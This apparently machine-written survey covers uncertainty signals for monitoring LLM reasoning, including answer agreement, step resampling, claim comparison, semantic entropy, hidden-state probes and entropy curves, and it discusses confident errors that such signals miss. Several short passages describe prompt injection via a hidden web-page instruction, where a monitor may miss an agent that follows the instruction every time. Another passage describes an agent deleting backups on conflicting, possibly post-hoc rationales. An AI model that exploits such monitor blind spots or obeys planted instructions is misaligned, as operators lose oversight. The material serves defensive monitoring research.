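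Calibration makes a score match how often answers are correct, but it doesn't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on most questions, and about half of those answers were wrong. A monitor that assigned 52% confidence to all of them could be well calibrated and still be unable to identify the wrong ones. Across Ding's combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On the same data, Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. Most of these samples came from plain prompts, and the one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning had the lowest error rate in the table, so agreement may work better for models that reason at length.

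Calibration can also reduce the number of responses needed for each new question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes sampling two responses to each of many unlabelled questions and training a calibrator on whether each pair matches. The calibrator then predicts the agreement rate for a new question from a single response. Without labels, however, there is no guarantee that the predicted agreement rate reflects correctness.

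### Resampling a single step

Comparing final answers gives one score for a whole set of traces. To find out where a trace became unstable, a monitor can resample individual steps. Gani and colleagues sampled ten continuations per step and had a second model compare them with the original. They capped continuations at 200 tokens and tested at most 20 evenly spaced steps per trace, always including the first and last.

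The cap still allows 40,000 extra tokens and 200 judgements per trace. Gani and colleagues' smaller reasoning-trained models wrote traces with median lengths of 7,300 to 9,900 tokens, so checking a trace of that length could take four to six times as many tokens as writing it. The researchers found only a weak relation between the scores and how decisive each step sounded, with a rank correlation of 0.16. They did not test whether low scores identify wrong steps, and the average scores are not encouraging. QwQ-32B averaged 0.79 on olympiad problems, of which it answered 87% correctly, and 0.70 on HLE, of which it answered 11% correctly.

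This may be partly because a resampled step builds on any mistakes before it. Suppose a trace calculates 17 × 6 as 112 (it is 102) and then adds 8 to get 120. If the monitor cuts the trace after the multiplication, all ten continuations will probably also reach 120, and the addition will look stable. Resampling could expose the mistake only if the monitor cut the trace before the multiplication.

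The same limit applies to an agent that has read a planted instruction. Resampling its next action measures how consistently the agent follows that instruction. The monitor may detect the instability if three in ten continuations follow it, but there is no instability to detect if all ten do. Resampling should be better at finding a step that somebody inserted into the trace by hand, because the model would rarely write the same step itself.

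In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) take questions with known answers, cut a model's response short, sample many completions, and record the share that reach the right answer. They then train a model to predict that share from the partial response, which moves most of the sampling from monitoring to training. After the first paragraph of a GSM8K solution, the predictions reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for two earlier methods. Unlike Gani and colleagues' score, the predicted share can be low at a step that the model would repeat every time, if such steps led to wrong answers in training.

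### Comparing claims and routes

A monitor can also check whether different paths make the same claims. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023 to detect invented facts, compares a response with other responses sampled from the same model. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives two simple scores for a claim. A separate model decides whether each additional sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. The first score is the share of all these samples that support the claim, and the second is the share among only those that mention it.

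If six of ten samples support a claim, one contradicts it and three omit it, the first score is 0.60 because it counts all ten samples, and the second is 0.86 because it leaves out the three omissions. The second seems better suited to reasoning traces. One of the two correct solutions to Henry's problem places the second stop at mile 45 and the other never mentions that number, but the omission isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

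*All Roads Lead to Rome* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) combines the steps of all the sampled paths in a graph. The graph starts at the question, connects the steps of each path in order, and joins all paths with the same final answer at a single endpoint. Another model identifies steps in different paths that mean the same thing, and the method links those too. The simplest of the paper's three scores is the share of all routes through the graph that end at a given answer.

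Suppose two sampled two-step reasoning paths reach the answer 12, and a third path reaches 15. Plain agreement for 12 is 2/3. If the first steps of the two agreeing paths mean the same thing, a route can begin on one path and cross to the other. There are then four routes to 12 and one to 15, which raises the score for 12 to 4/5. A second score counts local and distant connections to each answer. A third score merges equivalent steps and gives more weight to routes that pass through steps shared by many paths.

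On MATH-500, the third score raised the AUROC from 0.753 for plain agreement to 0.815 for a Gemma model, and from 0.793 to 0.840 for a Llama model. The larger improvement reported in the paper's text, from 0.609 to 0.815, is over asking the model whether its own answer is true. Sending the 15% of questions with the lowest confidence to a larger model raised accuracy from 49.8% to 54.6%, which is more than half of the gain from sending every question (58.1%).

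This method requires many comparisons. Ten paths of eight steps each, for example, produce 2,880 pairs of steps from different paths. Shared steps also raise an answer's score, so a mistake that many paths repeat will make their answer look more reliable. Each score is a share of the total over all sampled answers, so it is always 100% when every path gives the same answer.

### Consistency within one trace

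*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get a consistency signal from one trace, without repeated sampling. The system splits the trace into claims and a conclusion, and a judge model checks whether each claim has support in the source material, follows from earlier steps and helps justify the conclusion. A small trained network estimates confidence from the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace, and a second stage adjusts the estimate using the judge's findings and other features of the trace.

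On HotpotQA, the first stage reached an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.749 for the best earlier method. The second stage reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy to 0.011, from 0.020 with a standard calibration method. The judging stage also decides whether the final answer counts as correct, so part of this second improvement may arise because its assessments of the steps predict its own assessment of the answer.

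ChainUQ needs fewer samples but requires hidden states, labelled training data and a judge. Yu and colleagues mainly used a model with 24 billion parameters as the judge. Their main comparisons include no method that samples several paths, so they don't show whether consistency within one trace can replace agreement between traces. The two can easily differ, because a trace can follow perfectly from a false premise that most other samples would contradict.

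### When paths agree for incompatible reasons

Suppose an agent has to decide whether it may delete a folder of old backups, and the monitor samples ten paths. All ten conclude that it may. Five base this on the claim that the folder is empty, and the other five on the claim that it contains files but all of them have copies elsewhere. At least five paths therefore rest on a false claim.

All the samples give the same answer, so the agreement rate and every graph score are 100% and the entropy over the answers is zero. Comparing claims reveals the disagreement, because five samples support "the folder is empty" and five contradict it, which makes both claim scores 0.5. Resampling also gives about 0.5 at the step where each path describes the folder, but the later steps follow from that description. If the other 19 tested steps score 1, the average is 0.975, so the monitor should use the lowest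 step score as well as the mean. A judge that reads one trace at a time will find nothing wrong unless it can see what the folder contains.

The disagreement matters because, although deletion is safe on either account, both accounts may be false. The folder may hold a file that exists nowhere else, a possibility that none of the ten paths considers. Henry's two solutions also took different routes, but all their intermediate claims were true together, so each gave some support to the other. The backup paths agree on the action but undermine each other's reasons.

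This pattern might also mean that the model decided to delete the folder first and justified the decision afterwards, but it could equally mean that the model guessed about a folder it had not inspected. In either case, the operator can see from the conflicting claims what to check, and can list the folder's contents to find out whether it is empty.

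## Semantic entropy over candidate answers

Counting agreeing answers requires a rule for which answers are the same. The rule is simple for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free-text answers such as "Paris" and "It is Paris" can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups. Like the agreement rate, it requires several samples per question and is subject to sampling error.

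### How to calculate it

The standard method comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which the journal Nature published in June 2024. Three of the four authors had presented an earlier version in 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
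3. Give each group a probability, either its share of the samples or the summed probabilities of its strings.
4. Take the entropy over the groups.

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The test has to run in both directions because "He was born in Paris" entails "He was born in France", but not the reverse. A separate language model judges entailment, and it needs the question as well as the answers because "Paris" alone is not a claim. Comparing ten samples takes 18 judgements if they all share one meaning and up to 90 if they all differ.

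Suppose the ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. If we count each string as a separate answer, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.03 nats. If we group the strings by meaning, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.8(0.22) + 0.2(1.61) = 0.50 nats, so about half of the string entropy came from differences in wording.

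Farquhar and colleagues call that count-based calculation the discrete version. A monitor with access to log-probabilities can instead use the model's own probabilities for the distinct strings. If the model gives "Paris" 0.45, "It is Paris" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.15, these add up to 0.85, because the model could also have written strings that were not sampled. Dividing by 0.85 gives the Paris group a probability of 0.82 and the Lyon group 0.18, and the entropy is 0.47 nats. A string's probability shrinks with every token, which makes longer answers harder to compare. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens, although they acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification.

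### Entropy compared with the agreement rate

Entropy and the agreement rate always rank questions in the same order when the samples form only one or two groups, but they can differ when there are three or more. Samples that split 7-2-1 and samples that split 7-1-1-1 both have an agreement rate of 70%, but their entropies are 0.80 and 0.94 nats, so an entropy alarm set at 0.9 nats would flag only the second. The two measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. A 5-5 split has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an agreement rate of 50%, so it is the least uncertain of the three splits by entropy but the most uncertain by agreement.

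The better choice depends on what the alarm is for. If the operator wants to know whether the most common answer is right, the 5-5 split is more worrying, because at least one of the two tied answers must be wrong. Several unrelated guesses are a stronger sign that the model has no basis for answering.

The choice also matters more for some kinds of question. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes a related measure, counted how many groups the answers to each question formed. Questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and SVAMP (simple maths problems) usually had one or two groups, while about 30% of questions from SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia) had six or more. A monitor for short maths answers could use either measure with much the same result.

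### The Nature study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SVAMP, SQuAD, BioASQ (life sciences) and NQ-Open (real Google searches). They withheld the background passages that come with some questions, because the models would have made too few mistakes to study if they had seen them. Each model wrote ten sentence-length answers for the entropy calculation and one more at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers marked this extra answer right or wrong.

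| Score | Average AUROC over 30 model-dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |

P(True) gives the model up to 20 labelled examples, then shows it its own sampled answers and measures the probability it assigns to the best one being true. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

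Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Much of what a monitor for misconduct would look for is therefore outside the method's scope.

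The AUROC of 0.790 covers all wrong answers, including those that are not arbitrary, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. This is plausible but hard to check independently, because confabulations are defined as answers that change with the random seed, which is very nearly what semantic entropy measures.

### Grouping errors and long answers

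Mistakes in the grouping step directly change the score. If ten answers mean the same thing but the program puts three of them in a separate group, the entropy rises from zero to 0.61 nats and may cause a false alarm. If the program merges answers that conflict, the entropy falls and the monitor may miss an error.

An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows the first kind of mistake. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the program treated them as different meanings and flagged a confabulation. Most people asking the question would not want that distinction, though a historian might, and strict grouping can't allow for this difference. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) describes a softer alternative, Kernel Language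 Entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of separate groups.

Longer answers make the problem worse. If two biographies agree on nine facts and contradict each other on the tenth, strict entailment puts them in different groups, just as if they had contradicted each other throughout. Two correct solutions to a maths problem may use different steps and so fail to entail each other. Ten such solutions would form ten groups, with the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats, even though they all reach the same answer.

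Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 individual claims from biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the entropy over those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The questions are necessary because a resampled sentence might cover the person's family where the original covered their career, which would look like disagreement.

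A monitor could split a reasoning trace into claims in the same way, but checking each claim would take several model calls. The reasoning studies described below avoid this by grouping only final answers, which are usually numbers or multiple-choice options.

### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because it requires ten samples per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, or probe, to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, so that no extra samples are needed after training. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from one greedily decoded answer, sampled ten more answers, and labelled the question as having high or low semantic entropy. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts this label from the hidden state.

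The labels come from the model's own answers, so nobody has to know which answers are right. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, the probes predicted wrong answers better than similar probes trained on correctness, by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points depending on the model. On familiar kinds, the two did about equally well. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than the correctness of its answers, which also depends on facts outside the model.

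In another experiment, a small Llama 2 model received the background passages for TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without passages. This makes it less likely that the probe only recognises certain topics.

The probes use less computation than sampled semantic entropy, but they detected errors less well. They also need hidden states, which hosted services don't provide. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would share its limitations, such as missing a false answer that the model gives every time.

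Kossen and colleagues found that a probe works almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A monitor could use this to decline questions that the model is likely to answer arbitrarily. However, this score is computed before the trace exists, so it can't show whether a particular trace went wrong.

### Estimating the entropy from fewer samples

With only two samples, the discrete entropy is either zero, if the answers match, or 0.69 nats, if they don't. A model that answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time will give a matching pair in 68% of cases, so the estimate will usually be zero even though the true entropy is 0.50 nats.

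Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian statistics to improve the estimate. Their method starts with a prior distribution over the ways the model's probability might be spread across meanings, updates it after each sample, and computes the average entropy under the updated distribution. Suppose there are two possible meanings and, at first, every split between them is equally plausible. The estimated entropy is 0.46 nats after two matching answers and 0.25 after ten. The discrete version gives zero in both cases, so it doesn't reflect how much stronger the evidence is after ten answers.

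The program also uses the probability of each sampled string. A meaning is at least as probable as the strings that express it, so even a single sample can be informative. For example, if the model gave the string "Paris" a probability of 0.95, the entropy over two meanings can't exceed 0.20 nats. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate it from 200 training questions.

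Their method matched the AUROC of earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples on average. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, it raised the AUROC over the discrete version by 0.04 to 0.11 with two samples, but by no more than 0.03 with five, so it adds little for an operator who can take five samples. The method can also take more samples for questions where its estimate is still uncertain, which uses a fixed total number of samples more efficiently.

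The same experiments suggest that semantic entropy's large lead over P(True) in the Nature study was partly due to the models of the time. P(True) did worse than chance on all four datasets for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For a newer 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, it reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for discrete semantic entropy with five samples.

The Bayesian method requires log-probabilities, which would be nearly useless for this purpose with long reasoning traces. An answer's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that could lead to it, and each trace adds almost nothing. A trace of 5,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats has a probability of $e^{-1500}$, so the lower bound it sets on its answer's probability is effectively zero. Counting how often each answer is sampled still works. String probabilities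 also work if the monitor holds one trace fixed and samples only the short answer after it.

### When every answer has the same meaning

If all the samples for a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and a model from Baidu's ERNIE family on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions. Among questions with a single group, the share of wrong answers ranged from 14% for ERNIE on TriviaQA to 44% for Qwen on the Chinese questions.

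Their alternative uses the logits in place of probabilities. Logits of 10, 8 and 7 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 20, 18 and 17, because the softmax depends only on the differences. Ma and colleagues argue that the discarded level carries information, since networks tend to produce higher logits for familiar material. For a group $C$ out of $n$ samples, where sample $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, their score is

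$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the chosen token. A lower value means more confidence. If eight of ten samples are in the group and their logits average 20, the score is −16, and with all ten it would be −20. The score therefore still rewards agreement but also varies among questions on which agreement is complete.

Across all questions, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. On questions whose answers all fell into a single group, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.5, it reached 0.59 to 0.67. This is a real improvement, but the method would still make a weak alarm. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Ma and colleagues' figures imply a detection rate between 12% and 20%, compared with 5% for flagging answers at random.

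The theory behind the score is also weak. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so the training objective doesn't tie the logits' overall level to the model's knowledge. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies and behave like them only because of side effects of initialisation and regularisation. Each model would probably need its own threshold. The monitor also needs raw logits, which rules out most hosted models.

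### An entropy curve over a reasoning trace

One can also compute semantic entropy within a single trace by sampling completions after each step and measuring the entropy over their answers. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) asked which property of the resulting entropy curve best predicts a correct answer, and proposed the no-rise rule that Cochran later tested. Zhao used Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, sampled five completions per step at a temperature of 0.7, and grouped answers that gave exactly the same number.

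Zhao called a curve monotone if it never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Of the 300 traces, 221 had monotone curves, and 68.8% of those were correct, compared with 46.8% of the rest. Answering only the questions with monotone curves raised accuracy by 5.8 points over the 63.0% for all 300, at 73.7% coverage.

The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). The average fall was slightly larger in wrong traces than in correct ones, 0.68 nats against 0.59. On an easy question, all five completions may be right from the first step, so the entropy starts at zero and cannot fall. On a hard question, it starts high and can fall a long way as the model settles on a wrong answer.

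Token entropy seems to behave differently. *InfoDensity* (2026) reports that, on four maths datasets, per-token entropy fell faster and ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The two results are compatible because token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, which can stay high after the answer is settled.

Zhao's rule is weaker as an alarm than the 22-point gap in accuracy suggests. Flagging every trace with a rise would catch 42 of the 111 wrong traces and 37 of the 189 correct ones, for a detection rate of 38% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The AUROC is 0.591. Simply sampling a few complete traces and keeping the questions with the most agreement worked better for less:

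| Method | Accuracy on the 221 questions kept | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| No rise in the entropy curve | 68.8% | about 1,500 |
| Agreement between three traces | 70.6% | 831 |
| Agreement between five traces | 69.7% | 1,386 |

The gaps amount to only a few questions, and the curve has the advantage of showing where in the trace the uncertainty rose. Zhao presents it as a way to pick out doubtful traces that takes little compute, and doesn't claim that it beats voting. The figure of 1,500 tokens is an estimate, based on the 235 tokens he measured for the trace and an assumed length of about 50 tokens per completion.

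The size of the effect is also in doubt. Three more runs with other random seeds gave gaps of 5, 8 and 14 points. On the full GSM8K test set the gap was 11.5 points, and keeping only the monotone traces raised accuracy by just 3.7 points. The model solved about 90% of the problems in that run, compared with 63% in the first experiment, and a random choice of 300 problems can't explain such a difference. The effect was larger on MATH-500, where monotone traces were right 63.7% of the time and the others 30.4%, but only 27% of traces were monotone.

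Many rises in entropy are probably sampling noise. Suppose the model's true answer distribution stays at 90% for one answer and 10% for another at every step. With five samples per step, one completion with the less likely answer raises the measured entropy from zero to 0.50 nats, and the measured entropy has a 27% chance of rising between any two successive steps. Longer traces have more chances to show such a rise. In Zhao's data, 81% of traces with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more, although the rule still predicted correctness after he controlled for length. The same noise may explain why almost every trace from a distilled DeepSeek model broke the rule in Cochran's test.

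When Zhao replaced the entropy at each step with agreement (the share of the most common answer), the rule classified 298 of the 300 traces the same way.

### When falling entropy means progress

Answer entropy also falls when a model settles on a wrong answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states what must hold for a fall to be a good sign. If a step changes the probability of a right answer from $p$ to $p'$, its gain is $\ln(p'/p)$. The average gain must be positive among steps that lower the answer entropy.

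Suppose a step lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises that of a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats, but the gain is −1.39. The condition permits such steps as long as better ones outweigh them. The definition of entropy doesn't guarantee the condition, so it has to come from training.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open models on four sets of maths and science questions. In base models, which have learned only to continue text, falling entropy did not reliably indicate progress. The link was generally stronger in models trained further on instructions or reasoning, and in a controlled fine-tuning experiment it emerged during that training. It could still weaken on problems too hard for the model. An operator therefore has to check the link for each model and kind of task, and may find it weakest on the hardest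 problems, where a warning would be most useful.

The entropy curve also misses changes in the leading answer, which *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* measures by total variation, or half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probabilities of the answers 12 and 18 change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the entropy stays the same but the total variation is 0.6. The paper also sorts failed traces by whether the right answer never led, led at first and then lost the lead, or took the lead partway through and then lost it. This sorting requires the answer key, but a monitor without one can still count how often the leading answer changes.

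Measuring the total variation between the answer distributions before and after each step might help detect tampering, although none of these studies tests it. Suppose an agent is comparing two suppliers, and every completion favours the first until the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, after which every completion favours the second. The entropy is zero throughout, but the total variation at that step is 1, its maximum. The same jump would occur if the page truthfully reported that the first supplier had closed, so an operator can use the jump to find the page but still has to read it to check for tampering.

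### Use with reasoning models

Like the agreement rate, the discrete version of semantic entropy works with hosted reasoning models but requires a complete trace for every sample.

Ma and colleagues compared Semantic Energy with semantic entropy on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. They discarded the traces and grouped only the final responses to the Chinese questions. Semantic Energy did better, as it had without reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' sixteen models also include some trained by reinforcement learning. However, good results on short factual answers may not carry over to long reasoning. Althoubi found that wrong answers match each other more often when a model reasons, and matching errors lower the entropy.

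That is a particular risk when developers use low entropy to choose training data. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) proposes sampling several reasoning paths for each unlabelled question, keeping questions with low semantic entropy, and training on a path that leads to the majority answer. If the paths agree on a wrong answer, training would teach the model to repeat it, and semantic entropy would then be even less likely to reveal the error.

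Entropy curves are harder to obtain because, like Gani and colleagues' test of single steps, they require resuming the raw trace. Zhao limited completions to 150 tokens, which is enough to finish a grade-school problem but not a long chain of reasoning. With 50 steps, five completions per step and 2,000 tokens per completion, the curve for one trace would take 500,000 tokens. The program could avoid most of those tokens by forcing an immediate answer after each step, but it would then measure the answers the model gives when interrupted, which may differ from those it would have reached by continuing to reason.

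## Errors that leave no sign of uncertainty

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high probability and repeats when sampled again. For example, a model might answer the bat-and-ball question with 0.10 with probability 0.99, and with the correct answer, 0.05, with probability 0.01. The entropy over the two answers is then 0.06 nats, and ten samples all match in 90% of cases. If every step of the trace points to 0.10, the answer distribution never shifts either. A second model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.99 has the same entropy and the same rate of matching samples.

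### What the argument covers

A score computed only from the probabilities of the answers must be the same for those two models. More samples or a better entropy estimator won't help, because they only make the estimate of the same distribution more precise. The agreement rate, semantic entropy and step-to-step changes in either all have this limitation.

The argument applies less strictly to scores computed from tokens, because token entropy can stay high after the answer is settled. Such a score can pick out some confident errors, but only if their wording or length happens to differ from that of correct traces. That difference can also make errors score as less uncertain than correct traces. Chen and colleagues suggested this for ReClor, though formatting failures probably explain much of that result.

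The argument does not apply to other sources of information. A program can check the arithmetic and find that if the ball costs 0.10, the bat costs 1.10 and the total is 1.20, which contradicts the question. A retrieved document, a second model or a predictor trained on other traces may also expose the error, unless it contains the same mistake. Hidden states and raw logits hold information that the output probabilities lack. The same model can also help if the monitor asks it a different question, such as whether 0.10 is correct, because its answers to that question have their own probability distribution.

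### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much of this information detectors can use. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. For each model, they built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with errors that varied, and added equal numbers of correct answers to both. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of short factual questions.

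| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy could hardly separate errors from correct answers in the last column, because the selection rule admits only errors whose samples all agree. Their entropy is close to zero, the lowest possible value, so correct answers can only tie with them or have higher entropy. Token probabilities do little better than chance, while hidden states still separate many confident errors from correct answers. However, the hidden-state classifiers were trained on labelled errors, and their AUROCs on repeated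 errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the training questions came from the other dataset.

Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer, then trained another classifier on the second model's hidden states. Large models from a different family helped most, probably because they make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Errors overlapped much more on the Colombian law questions, where models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option, but those questions were multiple choice, which allows far fewer wrong answers than free-form questions do.

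### Falsehoods that build on earlier ones

In a long answer, a model may show uncertainty when it makes its first error but little when it makes later ones. Suppose a model writing about a little-known chemist shows uncertainty about which prize she won and names one she never received. It then describes the award ceremony. Because the prize is already in the text, the model may show little uncertainty in the description, although it is also false.

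*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy drops for such follow-on claims. Four Qwen3 models answered open-ended prompts on 401 topics with their reasoning mode off. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and checked each one. For each claim, another model judged whether each of 25 sampled answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's semantic entropy was the entropy over those three groups.

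| Model | Mean entropy, first unsupported claim | Mean entropy, unsupported claims directly after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The score was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims, which outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one. Chakrabarti also describes a consistency check based on SelfCheckGPT but gives no results for it.

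Chakrabarti's conclusion that semantic entropy "goes blind" on follow-on claims is stronger than the data allow. A lower average doesn't give a detection rate, which also depends on the scores of supported claims, and the comparison doesn't include them. The score's treatment of omissions may explain part of the drop. If none of the 25 answers mentions the ceremony, all fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, just as if all 25 had confirmed it. If one answer supports the claim and the other 24 omit it, the entropy is 0.17 nats, about the average for the largest model's follow-on claims. Counting only the answers that support a claim would flag both cases.

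The paper's explanation for the drop compares each model's next-token distribution $p$ with that of a larger model, $q$. For a possible next token $x$, let $\delta(x) = \ln p(x) - \ln q(x)$. If tokens follow $p$, the mean of $\delta$ is the KL divergence, and its mean square splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\delta^2] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

For the two models that swap the probabilities of "add" and "count", the divergence is 1.17 nats and the variance is 1.67. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and argues that a model's own entropy can't reveal it, because the variance depends on $q$. Entropy and variance could still be correlated, and in Qwen3-8B both jumped at the first unsupported claim. Entropy then lost half of its rise within a fraction of a token, while the standard deviation of $\delta$ took about four tokens to do so. Classifying tokens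 by $\delta$ separated unsupported from supported claims with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, so an outside reference provides a modest signal.

The paper's title refers to a decline within each answer. On the same prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 63% at the start of an answer to 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from about 11% to 28% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The larger model therefore got worse faster but was more accurate throughout. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the chance that an unsupported claim would be followed by another was 80% for Qwen3-0.6B and 50% for Qwen3-8B. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell further, from 74% to 29%, so the ratio between the two chances rose with model size. The study did not cover reasoning traces, which may behave differently because models often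 go back to check earlier steps.

### How common confident errors are

Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors make up a large part of all errors, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. This may have been true of the Llama 2 generation but may no longer be. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of all errors, even if models make fewer errors overall.

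The count depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. If a wrong answer is a single token with a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, and only one other token is possible, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time at that temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the token's probability to 0.988, and all 15 samples would give it 83% of the time. Many of the errors that Tan and colleagues class as self-consistent might therefore vary across samples at a higher temperature.

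Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child with a school project. In between 10% and 40% of the new errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. About 20% of the errors began with a token whose probability was at least 0.5 in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

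These percentages cover only errors on questions that the model could answer, so they aren't the share of confident errors among all errors. They do suggest a test that takes little compute: removing the surrounding story and asking the question again. Resampling with the story in place would miss errors that the model repeats, but the model answers the plain question correctly in these cases because Simhi and colleagues selected them on that basis.

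### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model's evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. Sampling the answers in those proportions gives an average reward of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while always choosing the first gives 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model towards zero entropy on questions it will get wrong 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that models trained this way can put much of their probability on a single output.

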